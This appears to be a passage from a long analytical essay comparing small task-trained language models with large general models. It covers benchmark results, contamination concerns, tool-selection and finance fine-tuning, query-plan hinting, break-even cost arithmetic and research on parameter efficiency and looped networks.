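| AIME 2024 | 6.7% | 80.3% | 79.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 4.3% | 74.4% | 70.0% |
| HMMT 2025, a harder school contest | 0.6% | 50.4% | 41.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 0.0% | 55.9% | 65.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 16.4% | 46.7% | 71.5% |

VibeThinker's lead over R1 is equivalent to about a seventh of one problem on AIME 2024 and a little over one problem on AIME 2025. The comparison also used an outdated version of R1. DeepSeek had released an update in May 2025 that scored 87.5% on AIME 2025 and 79.4% on HMMT, well ahead of VibeThinker.

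A more telling comparison is with DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, which scored 22.7% on AIME 2025. VibeThinker scored 74.4% at the same size, so better training added over 50 points. Xu and colleagues do not report how much of the gain came from the data and how much from their two-stage method.

### The 2026 successor and its gap in knowledge

*VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) doubled the model's size and changed the base to Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. Raschka points out in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* that the network's design is ordinary and the post-training is the interesting part. "Strong teacher models" wrote several solutions to each problem, and the team kept those with verified answers or code that ran correctly. The team then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science in turn. Finally, they trained the model on the best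 of its own traces and on following instructions.

| Model | AIME 2026 | IMO-AnswerBench | LiveCodeBench v6 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 94.3% | 76.4% | 80.2% | 70.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, 671 billion | 94.2% | 78.3% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 93.3% | 81.8% | 85.0% | 87.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.1% | 78.5% | 84.8% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.7% | 83.1% | 87.4% | 91.9% |

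All five models score within about one problem of each other on AIME 2026, so that test hardly separates them any more. On the 400 harder problems in IMO-AnswerBench, the small model comes last, though only by two to seven points. The other models' scores come from published reports and leaderboards, so the test conditions may differ.

The team also reports higher scores with a procedure that uses more inference compute. The model makes 32 attempts at a problem, lists five key claims from each and tries to refute them. An attempt's weight is the share of its claims that survive, raised to the fifth power, so one refuted claim lowers the weight from 1 to 0.33. The procedure then picks the answer with the highest total weight. This raised the AIME 2026 score to 97.1% and the IMO-AnswerBench score to 80.6%. But 32 attempts by a model with 3 billion parameters take more computation than one attempt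 of the same length by DeepSeek V3.2, which uses about 37 billion parameters per token.

On GPQA Diamond the small model trails the four large ones by 12 to 22 points, and the extra attempts added less than three. Xu and colleagues explain this with their compression-coverage hypothesis, which holds that reasoning reuses a few procedures, such as search and error correction, that fit into few parameters, whereas facts have to be stored one by one. The scores fit this account but don't test it directly. GPQA questions need reasoning as well as facts, and the score rose from 46.7% to 70.2% between the two VibeThinker models, a large gain for a doubling of size. Letting the model search a science textbook would be a better test, because the gap should nearly close if the model lacks only facts.

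### Two easy problems in a row

A model can also do well on contest problems and still fail easily when problems are altered. In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) joined pairs of GSM8K questions so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. In their example, the first question asks how many female unicorns live in the Scottish Highlands if a third of the world's 27 unicorns live there and two thirds of those are female. The answer, 6, becomes X in the second question, where Peter's locker has a volume of X cubic inches. His locker is a quarter the size of Zack's, which is half the size of Timothy's, so Timothy's is 48 cubic inches.

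A model that gets 90% of each set of questions right should solve about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the pairs. The study measures the gap as

gap = accuracy on pairs − (accuracy on first questions × accuracy on second questions).

Most models fell short of the expected score. Hosseini and colleagues compared a cheap and an expensive model from each of four families, and the cheap ones fell short by 2 to 12 times as much, although they did nearly as well on single questions. Training on mathematics did not remove the problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved over 80% of MATH, a set of much harder contest problems, but under 60% of the chained school problems. Models usually went wrong by missing a detail such as "per month" because the other question was a distraction, or by making a mistake on the second question after solving the first.

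These models came before long reasoning was common, but later tests show that it has not removed the weakness. *R-HORIZON* (2025) links up to 16 problems in a chain and counts the chain as correct only if every answer is right. The 7-billion-parameter student of R1 scored 93.6% on single MATH problems. Independent errors at that rate would leave about 35% of the 16-problem chains correct, but the model solved none. The 32-billion-parameter student's score fell 34 points less than the smaller one's. R1 itself scored 87.3% on single AIME 2025 problems and 24.6% on chains of five, compared with the roughly 51% that independent errors would give. Some chains failed because the models stopped before reaching the last problem.

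Standard reinforcement learning does little to reduce this fragility, but training on chains of problems helps. After standard reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 93.6% to 95.6% on single MATH problems but fell from 11.8% to 8.4% on chains of eight. After training on chains of four, it solved 94.6% of the single problems and 50.6% of the chains of eight. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes the same asymmetry in tasks on data structures. At least part of the fragility therefore comes from the choice of training problems rather than the model's small size.

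Large models also have a version of this problem. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, split 354 contest problems into steps and gave six models, with 8 to 671 billion parameters, a plan of the steps and each step's answer. In 33–48% of cases, the models could solve every step separately but still failed the whole problem with this help. Excluding suspected marking errors, the range was 24–37%. The problems were chosen because a small Qwen model had failed them in this way, so the percentages would be lower on ordinary problems. Size was a poor guide to the results. Without help, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b solved 45.5% of the problems in at least one of eight attempts, compared with 40.4% for DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, and 14.7% for Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion.

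Neither test included VibeThinker. I expect it would do worse on chains of problems, since it was trained mainly on single problems with short final answers.

 

### Have the models seen the questions?

As with the Putnam problems, a model's training data may have included old contest questions. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that MATH was the most contaminated of the data sets it audited. Contamination may have inflated Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH, which would help to explain its odd result. Hosseini and colleagues checked for leaks in the school problems by changing a number in each. Most models did about as well on the changed questions, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the gaps on pairs.

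For VibeThinker-1.5B, Xu and colleagues point out that Alibaba released the base model in September 2024, before the 2025 contests. The base model therefore could not have been trained on the contest problems, but the later training happened in 2025, when the problems were already public. A filter removed examples from the later training data if they shared a run of ten words with a test question, but it would miss a reworded copy. The base model's low scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 (6.7% and 4.3%) also don't show whether the later data contained test problems.

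Fresh contests are better evidence. The Weibo team gave VibeThinker-3B the problems from eight LeetCode programming contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026, with four attempts at each. It passed on 123 of 128 attempts, while GPT-5.2 passed on 122 and GPT-5.3-Codex on all 128. The contests had only 32 problems, and most were easy for all the leading models. Still, a model that had only memorised old solutions could not have scored this well. Four of VibeThinker-3B's five failures came in one contest, probably on a single hard problem that GPT-5.3-Codex solved every time.

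### Hand-made contest strategies and a more general successor

Programming also offers a well-known opposing case, in which a more general model overtook a specialised one. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two systems on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. One, o1-ioi, was a version of the reasoning model o1 that had further training on code and used a strategy people had designed for this contest.

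The strategy divided each problem into its scored parts and generated 10,000 programs for each part. It ran the programs on test inputs that the model had written and grouped programs that gave the same outputs. It then ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants. In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 of 600 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. Fifty programs picked at random would have scored 156 on average, so the selection added 57 points. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem, the score was 362, just above the gold-medal line of about 360, so the system had often generated better programs than the 50 it selected.

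OpenAI later ran o3, a newer general model, on the same six problems. It generated 1,024 programs per problem, submitted the 50 that had taken the most reasoning, and scored 395.64 points within the 50-submission limit. During training, o3 had learned to do some of the checking itself. For example, it would write a slow but obviously correct program and compare its outputs with those of its faster solution on small inputs.

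The comparison gives o3 and o1-ioi the same problems and number of submissions, and o3 had fewer programs to choose from, which makes its result stronger. OpenAI also says that the contest took place after o3's training data ended and that a search found no leaked problems. But o3 had more reinforcement learning and newer data than o1-ioi, and OpenAI did not publish the size of either model. The result therefore shows that a better-trained model can do without this strategy, but not how much of the gain came from computing power or whether the strategy would have raised o3's score further.

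On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, o1 had a rating of 1673. The extra training on code raised this to 1807, and the full strategy raised it to 2214, so specialisation added 541 points in total. An early version of o3, the next general model, reached 2724 without that strategy, 510 points higher.

Hand-designed strategies still help weaker models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used a similar method of generating, grouping and ranking programs to bring gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, to gold-medal level at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics.

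### Evidence against scale, or a product of it?

VibeThinker-3B is good evidence that a trained model can solve contest problems without hundreds of billions of parameters. However, DeepSeek's early experiments suggest that it would be hard for a small model to learn to do so without large ones. Reinforcement learning without a teacher's traces did not meaningfully improve AIME performance in models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, which tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. It began to work well at 32 billion. A 7-billion-parameter model already specialised in mathematics did improve, to 22.3% on AIME 2024, but DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size scored 55.5%.

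The small contest models are therefore largely a product of scale. Large models found ways of reasoning that small ones could then learn with little compute. Because answers could be checked reliably, the small models could also improve enough to beat some of their predecessors, as the Lean provers did. The strongest evidence against this reading would be a 3-billion-parameter model that matched VibeThinker's scores without training on text from a larger model, and neither Weibo nor DeepSeek has reported one.

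The timing is also consistent with small models borrowing from large ones. VibeThinker-3B appeared in June 2026 with contest scores close to those of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which were already available in December 2025. On contest problems, a small model took about half a year to catch up with the best large ones, and by then the makers of those large models had released stronger ones.

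## Tool use, search and other fixed tasks: when a fine-tuned small model wins

Unlike contest problems, much of the work companies give AI agents repeats the same few steps, such as choosing a tool or looking up a figure. A company can collect thousands of examples of one step, have a program or another model check the answers, and fine-tune a small model on them. In 2026, two teams reported that models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, trained this way, beat general models at least 50 times their size. In both cases, the larger model dated from 2025 and the testers had not trained it on the task.

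### Choosing among 1,400 tools

An agent acts by calling tools, which are programs that do things like send an email or book a flight. Some public collections hold more than ten thousand tools, too many to describe in one prompt. Agents therefore usually rely on a retriever, a search program that ranks tools by how well their descriptions match the request. But a ranking doesn't show which tools the task needs. If someone wants a flight to New York and a hotel there, the top ten matches might all be for flights.

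Zhou, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection*, trained three Qwen3 models at Meta and Carnegie Mellon to run the search themselves:

1. The model splits the request into steps, here "book a flight" and "find a hotel".
2. For each step, an ordinary keyword search returns up to 15 candidate tools.
3. The model reads the candidates and picks one.

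The training data came from G3, one part of a public collection called ToolBench. G3 has 1,419 tools and about 21,000 training requests. Meta's Llama-4-Maverick, a general model with 402 billion parameters, wrote plans and reasoning for these requests, and the small models first learned to imitate them. Reinforcement learning followed, with 16 attempts at each prompt. A choice of tool earned 1 if it was exactly right and 0 otherwise. A plan earned

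2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of steps whose search finds a needed tool that no earlier step found. Recall is the sum of 1/rank for the tools found, divided by the number of tools needed, where rank is a tool's place in the search results.

Suppose a plan for the New York trip has three steps. The search ranks the flight tool first for one step and the hotel tool fourth for another, and finds nothing useful for the third. Precision is 2/3, recall is (1 + 1/4)/2 = 0.625, and the reward is 0.65. If the model drops the useless step and rewords the hotel step so that the hotel tool ranks first, the reward rises to 1, without anyone having to grade the plans by hand.

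A request counts as solved only if the model picks every needed tool and no others. G2 is another part of ToolBench, with 11,474 tools, about 9% of which also appear in G3. The first row shows Maverick's best result from several ways of prompting it.

| Model | ToolBench G3 | ToolBench G2 | Gorilla | CRAFT | TaskBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Maverick, prompted | 30.6% | 20.8% | 16.0% | 47.9% | 80.6% |
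| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 20.5% | 11.2% | 8.0% | 53.4% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained | 37.6% | 23.7% | 21.2% | 67.9% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 40.3% | 23.5% | 19.7% | 68.2% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 41.5% | 25.8% | 29.9% | 69.0% | 72.8% |

Training added 21 points to the 8-billion-parameter model on G3, while going from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters added only 4. The skill also carried over to Gorilla and CRAFT, which have different tools and where each request needs only one. Replacing the keyword search with a better retriever raised the G3 scores at every size, without retraining.

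TaskBench is the only test that combines unfamiliar kinds of tools with requests that need several of them. Maverick won it, but by only about eight of its 103 requests. Zhou and colleagues suggest that splitting up a request takes some knowledge of the field, which would explain why Maverick did best with a method that skipped that step.

Maverick was a weak baseline in other ways. It was 18 months old when the paper appeared, and the researchers prompted it but did not fine-tune it. The paper does not test Claude or ChatGPT, which earlier work had used for this task. When Maverick had to follow the same three stages as the small models, it scored 10.1% on G3, half the score of the untrained Qwen3-8B. Maverick also uses only 17 billion parameters for each token, about twice as many as the largest Qwen model, so the gap in size is smaller than it looks.

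The answer key may have helped the small models too. ToolBench's original key contains near-duplicates and tools the request doesn't call for, so Zhou and colleagues filtered it, partly with Maverick's help, and used the filtered key for both training and testing. A model trained on thousands of these answers can learn the key's conventions, whereas a prompted model has to guess them, and under exact matching one wrong guess makes the whole answer count as wrong. This can't explain the wins on Gorilla and CRAFT, which kept their original keys, so they are better evidence.

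### Financial questions for under $500

The data company Snorkel AI and the rLLM team at Berkeley trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer questions about American companies' annual reports. The model has to list the available tables, inspect their columns, write a database query and calculate the answer, without being given the report itself.

ZenML's *Using RL to Make a 4B Parameter Model Outperform a 235B Parameter* (2026), a summary of a talk by Snorkel, describes how two models handled a question about how much YouTube's advertising revenue grew from 2023 to 2024. Qwen3-235B guessed the name of a table, guessed again, and then made up an answer. The trained 4B model listed the tables first. When it requested a "revenue" column that didn't exist, it read the error message and found the right column. Snorkel calls this behavior tool discipline.

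According to rLLM's documentation, the team trained on 4,030 questions, and GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, judged the answers to set the reward. Snorkel AI's *How Tool Discipline Let a 4B Model Outsmart a 235B Giant* (2026) puts the cost at under $500 per run on eight H100 processors. A run took 21 hours, which implies a believable price of under $3 per processor-hour. In the team's internal tests, training only on single-table questions gave the best result, 66.3%, compared with 61.6% for a mixture of single-table and multi-table questions. Easy examples were apparently enough to teach the model to look before querying.

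The scores below come from the Hugging Face model card *rLLM FinQA 4B* and from the leaderboards in Snorkel AI's *SnorkelFinance*, *Finance Reasoning* and *Building FinQA* (2026).

| Model | SnorkelFinance, 290 questions | Finance Reasoning, 79 harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 27.9% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, after training | 59.7% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 51.4% | 18.9% |
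| GPT-5-nano | 50.0% | 26.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.7% | 37.9% |
| Grok 4 | 74.0% | 53.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 81.0% | not listed |
| GPT-5 | 81% | not listed |

The small model beat Qwen3-235B by 24 questions on the first test and about six on the second. Snorkel concludes that "tool discipline, not scale, is the bottleneck", but its own leaderboard makes that hard to accept, because the better general models already had whatever discipline the task needs. GPT-5 went on sale in August 2025, six months before Snorkel announced the small model, and scored 21 points higher without any training on the task from Snorkel.

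Qwen3-235B was also at a disadvantage in Snorkel's comparison. Its parameters were stored at reduced precision, which can lower accuracy. Judging by its name, it also appears to be the original release from spring 2025, while the small model was built on Alibaba's July 2025 update of Qwen3-4B. No one fine-tuned a larger model for comparison. rLLM's documentation includes a script for training a 30-billion-parameter model on the same questions but gives no score for it. That score would show whether size still helps when both models get the same training.

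There is no paper on these results, and the model card cites a blog post instead. Snorkel, which sells training data and environments of this kind, also wrote the benchmark, but the model, data and code are public, so anyone can repeat the test. The $500 covers only the training run and, as ZenML points out, leaves out the work of writing and checking the tasks. According to AI Engineer (2026), in notes on the same talk, finance specialists wrote the tasks, and each was checked to confirm that the available data could answer it.

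### Query plans, with a stopwatch as the judge

Some fixed tasks have a better way to check answers than asking another language model. A database such as Postgres can answer the same query in many ways, combining tables in different orders and by different methods. Its planner chooses one by estimating how many rows each step will produce, but the estimates are often wrong.

Bansal (2026), in *Training a 4B model to produce 81% faster query plans than Postgres*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write hints that steer the planner. A hint changes how Postgres finds the answer but not the answer itself, so a bad one wastes only time. In Bansal's illustration, a query counts the films linked to the Japanese studio Toho, and Postgres's own plan takes 118 milliseconds. The model tries four hints:

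| Hint | Time | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Combine the two company tables first, then add the films | 74 ms | +0.47 |
| Match the two company tables with a hash table | 96 ms | +0.21 |
| Use an index to read the films | 131 ms | −0.10 |
| Loop over the films and their company links | 163 ms | −0.32 |

These rewards fit the formula

reward = ln(time of Postgres's plan / time of the new plan).

The best hint earns a reward of ln(118/74) = 0.47. Because the reward is logarithmic, doubling the speed adds as much as halving it subtracts. The average reward also converts into a geometric mean speed-up, one of Bansal's two measures. That measure can overstate a planner's benefit. If one query drops from 10 milliseconds to 5 and another stays at 10 seconds, the geometric mean speed-up is 1.41, although the total time has hardly changed. Bansal also measures the speed-up of the whole workload.

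The 81% in the title is the small model's lead over Postgres's planner, a conventional program. This is evidence that a small model can learn the task well, but it doesn't show whether a large one would do better. Bansal addresses that question by comparing the trained model with the same model before training and with a frontier general model.

A planner that is itself a language model also adds its own running time. Writing even a short hint takes a noticeable fraction of a second, which is longer than the 44 milliseconds saved, so the planner is worthwhile only for queries that run repeatedly or are much slower to begin with.

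### Strong with a search engine, weak from memory

A fine-tuned model can be good at finding facts but bad at recalling them. In November 2026 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced Namazu Small, a 30-billion-parameter model for searching the web and reading long documents. Sakana started from the base model of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano and did all the later training itself. *Sakana Namazu Small* (2026) compares it with NVIDIA's own finished version of that model and with Nemotron 3 Super, which is four times as large. The averages in this table are calculated from the 25 separate scores that Sakana published.

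| Test | Nemotron 3 Nano, 30 billion | Namazu Small, 30 billion | Nemotron 3 Super, 120 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, average of 9 | 49.3 | 59.9 | 54.6 |
| BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find online) | 29.3 | 73.5 | 36.1 |
| Using supplied text and following instructions, average of 8 | 53.9 | 67.1 | 56.4 |
| Knowledge, average of 8 | 47.6 | 53.2 | 57.8 |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions from memory) | 9.1 | 6.8 | 18.1 |
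| Japanese SimpleQA | 9.2 | 8.0 | 24.9 |

Sakana's training more than doubled the BrowseComp score but did not improve recall of facts, where Namazu Small does slightly worse than NVIDIA's model of the same size. The larger model won seven of the eight knowledge tests. This fits the VibeThinker team's idea, described in the previous section, that reasoning procedures take up few parameters and facts take up many. However, the search and recall tests use different questions, so this is only a rough comparison.

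Most of the lead in web search also comes from one test. BrowseComp accounts for about four fifths of it, and without that test the averages are 58.2 and 56.9. The company tested its own product, published no paper, and compared it only with two Nemotron models. The results support the claim that a small model trained for search can beat a larger one from the same family, but they don't show how Namazu Small would do against the leading general models.

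### The case for small agents and the case against

In 2025, NVIDIA researchers published a position paper arguing that small language models, which they define as under 10 billion parameters, are the future of AI agents. O'Reilly reports that they credit these models with "significant benefits in cost-efficiency, adaptability, and deployment flexibility". An agent makes many model calls per job, and most are narrow and repetitive, so paying for a large general-purpose model to handle them looks wasteful.

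O'Reilly's article adds more recent cases. Terminus-4B takes over typing terminal commands from a larger model, and the overall system loses no ability. The Docling models, which start at 258 million parameters, turn PDF files into text. A company that runs its own model can also restrict the model's output, which it often can't do with a rented one.

Goedecke (2026), in *Just pick the smarter model*, argues instead that people should nearly always use the most capable model they can afford. His first argument is that a model with a higher price per token can cost less per solution. If it costs five times as much per token but needs a tenth of the tokens, the solution costs half as much. Similarly, on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra's lower effort settings scored worse in the standard setup and cost more.

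How far this applies depends on how many tokens there are to save. In tool selection, the model writes only a brief reason and a tool's identifier, which a more capable model can't make much shorter. The finance task leaves more room for savings, since a model that guesses table names wastes calls. But Snorkel found that even the leading general models, though more accurate, made more queries than they needed.

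Goedecke's other argument, which is harder to answer with a benchmark, is that people rarely know what their real problem is. A team may ask for a fix to an occasional sign-up error when the cause is an overloaded database that is also losing sign-ups nobody has noticed. A model just capable enough to fix the error would leave the database problem in place. The same could happen with financial questions. If a company has changed how it reports advertising revenue, a model trained to fetch two figures and divide them may return a meaningless growth rate. Benchmarks don't measure whether a model would notice such problems, because somebody has already decided what the question is.

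The two sides agree more than the titles of their articles suggest. Goedecke makes an exception for batch data processing and large mechanical rewrites, the work that best suits a small model. On the other side, O'Reilly's article cites Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla, who says general models make particular sense early in a company's life, while it is still working out what its problem is. The two sides still disagree about how much of an agent's work stays the same for long enough to be worth training a model on.

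### How many queries it takes to pay for the training

For a task that does stay the same, the choice comes down to arithmetic. If preparing the small model costs F, and each query costs c_L on the general model and c_S on the small one, the small model pays for itself after

N = F / (c_L − c_S)

queries. A listed price gives a realistic c_L. OpenRouter offers Sakana's larger Namazu model, which is based on Kimi K2.6, at $0.95 per million input tokens and $4.00 per million output tokens. Suppose a financial question takes 20,000 tokens of input, mostly tables, and 2,000 of output. It then costs 1.9 + 0.8 = 2.7 cents. Suppose also that the small model costs 0.3 cents per question, and that data, testing and staff time bring the full cost of preparing it to $50,000.

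| Case | General model, per query | Small model, per query | Queries to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| F = $500, the training run alone | 2.7 cents | 0.3 cents | 21,000 |
| F = $50,000 | 2.7 cents | 0.3 cents | 2.1 million |
| F = $50,000, general model at half the price | 1.35 cents | 0.3 cents | 4.8 million |
| F = $50,000, general model at a fifth of the price | 0.54 cents | 0.3 cents | 21 million |

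Snorkel's example customer, a firm with 50,000 queries a month, would recover $500 in under two weeks but would need three and a half years to recover $50,000. Prices of general models have been falling much faster than that. Each price cut also raises the number of queries needed to break even more than proportionally, because the small model's running cost doesn't fall with it. If the general model's price fell to a fifth, the firm would need ten times as many queries. If the tables or tools change and the model needs retraining, the firm has to pay part of F again.

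Mistakes can matter more than either price. If a wrong answer costs e to put right, and the two models answer correctly with probabilities a_L and a_S, the formula becomes

N = F / [c_L − c_S − e × (a_L − a_S)].

On Snorkel's benchmark, Kimi K2.5 scored 81.0% and the trained small model 59.7%, a gap of 21.3 percentage points. If each mistake costs 5 cents (e = 5), the saving per query falls from 2.4 cents to 1.3, and break-even rises from 2.1 million queries to 3.7 million. If a mistake costs more than about 11 cents, the small model never breaks even. An analyst's time costs far more than that, so for most firms the better general model would be cheaper on this task. The small model makes fewer mistakes than Qwen3-235B, so in that comparison, including the cost of mistakes increases the saving.

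The assumed 0.3 cents also depends on keeping the hardware busy. At the $3 an hour implied by Snorkel's training run, running one processor continuously costs about $2,200 a month, while sending 50,000 questions to the general model would cost $1,350. The firm would need about 81,000 questions a month before its own processor became cheaper. A 4-billion-parameter model can run on less expensive hardware than an H100, which would lower that number.

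Snorkel nevertheless estimates that the small model could cut costs by 90% at 50,000 queries a month. It doesn't show its calculation, but it compares a single processor for the small model with a cluster of machines for Qwen3-235B, so it seems to assume that the firm would otherwise host the large model itself. That is the right comparison for a bank that can't send its data to an outside company, and a 90% saving is plausible in that case.

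## What the small models that won have in common, and what they cost

The small models in all seven cases had help that their parameter counts don't reflect. In each case, a person first put the task into a form that suited training, and the model then trained on examples that could be marked automatically. Some also learned from much larger models, and one relied on a table of learned numbers about 70 times the size of the network.

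| Case | Small model | Opponent | Verifier | Source of examples | Human work in the formulation | Help from larger models | Lead in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku and mazes | 5–7 million | DeepSeek R1, 671 billion | Stored solution | 1,000 puzzles and altered copies | Symmetries; for Sudoku, fixed links between cells | None | Holds in text; gone if the opponent can write code |
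| ARC-AGI | 7 million | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Demonstration outputs | Public puzzles, up to 1,000 copies each | Symmetries, puzzle labels | None | Gone; Grok 4 was ahead from the start |
| Lyapunov functions | About 90 million | Conventional solvers | Algebra | Backward generation, 300 solver examples | Design of the generator | None | Mixed against solvers; untested on random systems against current general models |
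| Olympiad geometry | 151 million and an engine | GPT-4 | Deduction engine | 100 million generated theorems | Formal language, deduction rules, translation | None | Gone |
| Lean proofs | 8 billion | DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671 billion | Lean | Verified proofs, synthetic problems | Formal statements, Lean's library | Proofs, repairs, translations | Gone |
| Contest mathematics | 1.5 billion | DeepSeek R1, 671 billion | Final answer | Worked solutions, then practice | Choice of problems and their order | Worked solutions | Gone before release |
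| Workplace tasks | 1.7–8 billion | Llama-4-Maverick, Qwen3-235B | Answer key or another model | 4,000–21,000 requests | Tools, questions, answer keys | Plans or marking | Gone in finance; untested in tool choice |

### Which conditions every win shared

Three conditions hold in every row. The formats of the question and answer were fixed before training began. The answers could be marked automatically, although the financial task used another language model for this, which is less reliable than a program. The small model trained on at least a thousand examples of the kind of problem in the test, counting altered copies as examples.

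Other advantages appear in only some of the cases. The geometry, Lean and Lyapunov systems have a verifier that also works on new problems, so they can make many attempts and keep one that passes. The Sudoku and ARC networks have no such verifier, but they are the only ones that loop. In four cases (Sudoku, ARC, geometry and the workplace tasks), the testers compared a model trained for the task with a general model they had not trained for it.

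Whether a small model is trained with help from a larger one depends on the kind of output it produces. The four models with fewer than 200 million parameters learned from puzzles, formulas and diagrams, for which people or ordinary programs could supply the answers. The three with more than a billion parameters write in words or code, and all were trained using a larger model's output at some stage.

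### An experiment with a perfect verifier

In *Procedure without Judgment*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) created these conditions deliberately. A program called a policy allows or blocks an AI agent's requests based on ten facts, such as which tool the agent is trying to use. A model sees one decision and has to name the facts that forced it, without including any unnecessary ones. It can't see the policy, but it has 30 turns to try altered requests or ask whether a set of facts is enough. Only 124,416 requests are possible, so a program can work out every correct answer.

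Suppose an agent tries to email a file of passwords to an unknown domain. One rule blocks sending credentials to such a domain through an outbound tool, so the facts that force the decision are the tool, the domain and the credentials. A simple algorithm finds these three in exactly ten checks. It starts with all ten facts and tries removing each in turn, leaving a fact out if the rest still force the decision.

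Arunkumar and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 worked examples of this algorithm. The tuned model then gave an exact answer for 92% of 64 new requests, compared with 81% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had no training on the task and ran with extended reasoning off. The sample is too small to establish that lead. On three other policies, the tuned model's score fell to 48%, while Haiku got all 47 requests right.

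The small model had learned a fixed routine and ran ten checks even on a policy with only three facts. Its answers usually included the relevant facts along with some irrelevant ones. Transfer also failed in the other direction, as a copy trained on other policies scored 92% on those but 28% on the original one. The same algorithm solves every policy, so even with a perfect verifier, a win on a narrow task may not carry over to a closely related one.

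The experiment also suggests that a program may be a better teacher than a large model when somebody can write down the procedure. Small models trained on 148 examples from the algorithm scored 69–97% across three training runs, while those trained on 148 examples from Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 scored 36–53%, although both sets contained only correct answers. Contest mathematics has no procedure to write down, which is a good reason to copy a large model's reasoning there. The exact verifier was not enough on its own, since reinforcement learning with it changed the score of a model trained on the Claude examples by only three points, well within chance.

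### Why a few million parameters can be enough

A narrow task may need very little stored knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on controlled sets of facts and found that they can store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Sudoku needs far less. The rules forbid equal digits in 810 of the grid's 3,240 pairs of cells, so a list with one yes-or-no entry per pair contains all the constraints. At 2 bits per parameter, the list would take 1,620 parameters. The Tiny Recursive Model has 5 million, which leaves most of them for learning how to solve the puzzle.

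Reasoning with facts takes more parameters than storing them. In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained language models of many sizes from scratch on networks of facts with some links missing. A model might learn that A is B's father and B is C's father, then have to work out that A is C's grandfather. It had to choose the answer from ten options without writing out any steps.

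Larger models always fitted the training facts better. On the missing facts, however, performance stopped improving above a certain size, and with long training it got worse. Wang, Tan and colleagues define the optimal size as the smallest one that comes within a small margin of the best result any size can reach. They found that it grows in proportion to

H = N × (log₂ λ + R),

where N is the number of people or things in the network, log₂ λ measures how many ways lead onward from each of them, and R measures how varied the types of link are. Each extra bit of H needs about 124 more parameters. If N is 1,000, λ is 8 and R is 2, then H is 5,000 bits, which adds about 620,000 parameters. Doubling N while the other two stay the same adds another 620,000.

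The optimal size increased with the number of facts, things and types of link, but the number of logical rules had little effect on it. This may explain why Sudoku, with its few fixed rules, suits a small network so well. The formula predicted the optimal size for a real collection of 310,116 facts quite accurately. But the experiments replaced names with random numbers and allowed no written reasoning, so we can't infer from them how large a model needs to be for contest mathematics.

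### Repeated computation in place of separate layers

Running the same layers repeatedly also saves parameters on problems other than Sudoku. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) tested this on adding 32 three-digit numbers. A single layer got none of the sums right when used once and 99.6% right when used 12 times. Twelve separate layers, with 12 times the parameters, got them all right.

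Looping, or running the same layers repeatedly, does not increase how much a network can memorise. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu et al., 2025), networks trained to memorise invented biographies stored about 2 bits per parameter with or without loops. But on long arithmetic expressions, three layers used four times scored 92.2%, while 12 separate layers scored 34.8%. *CHASE* (2026) reports a similar result for a different type of network, with 99.35% for four layers used six times and 37.45% for 24 separate layers.

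In each comparison, the two networks did the same amount of computation, so looping must do more than add steps. It seems to make the procedure easier to learn. In *Inside the Loop* (2026), networks had to follow a chain of links. On one version of the task, a 32-layer network never got past the first link in any of three training runs, while a looped network with an eighth of the parameters learned the first six links in one of three.

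Looping has limits, too. Zhu and colleagues trained a 2.6-billion-parameter language model with four loops, and its score on the AIME 2025 contest fell from 50.3% to 24.3% when it ran eight. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) points out that earlier work had not shown looped language models to be better once developers choose the best model size and amount of data for a given compute budget. Looping clearly saves parameters, but it is less certain that it saves computation.

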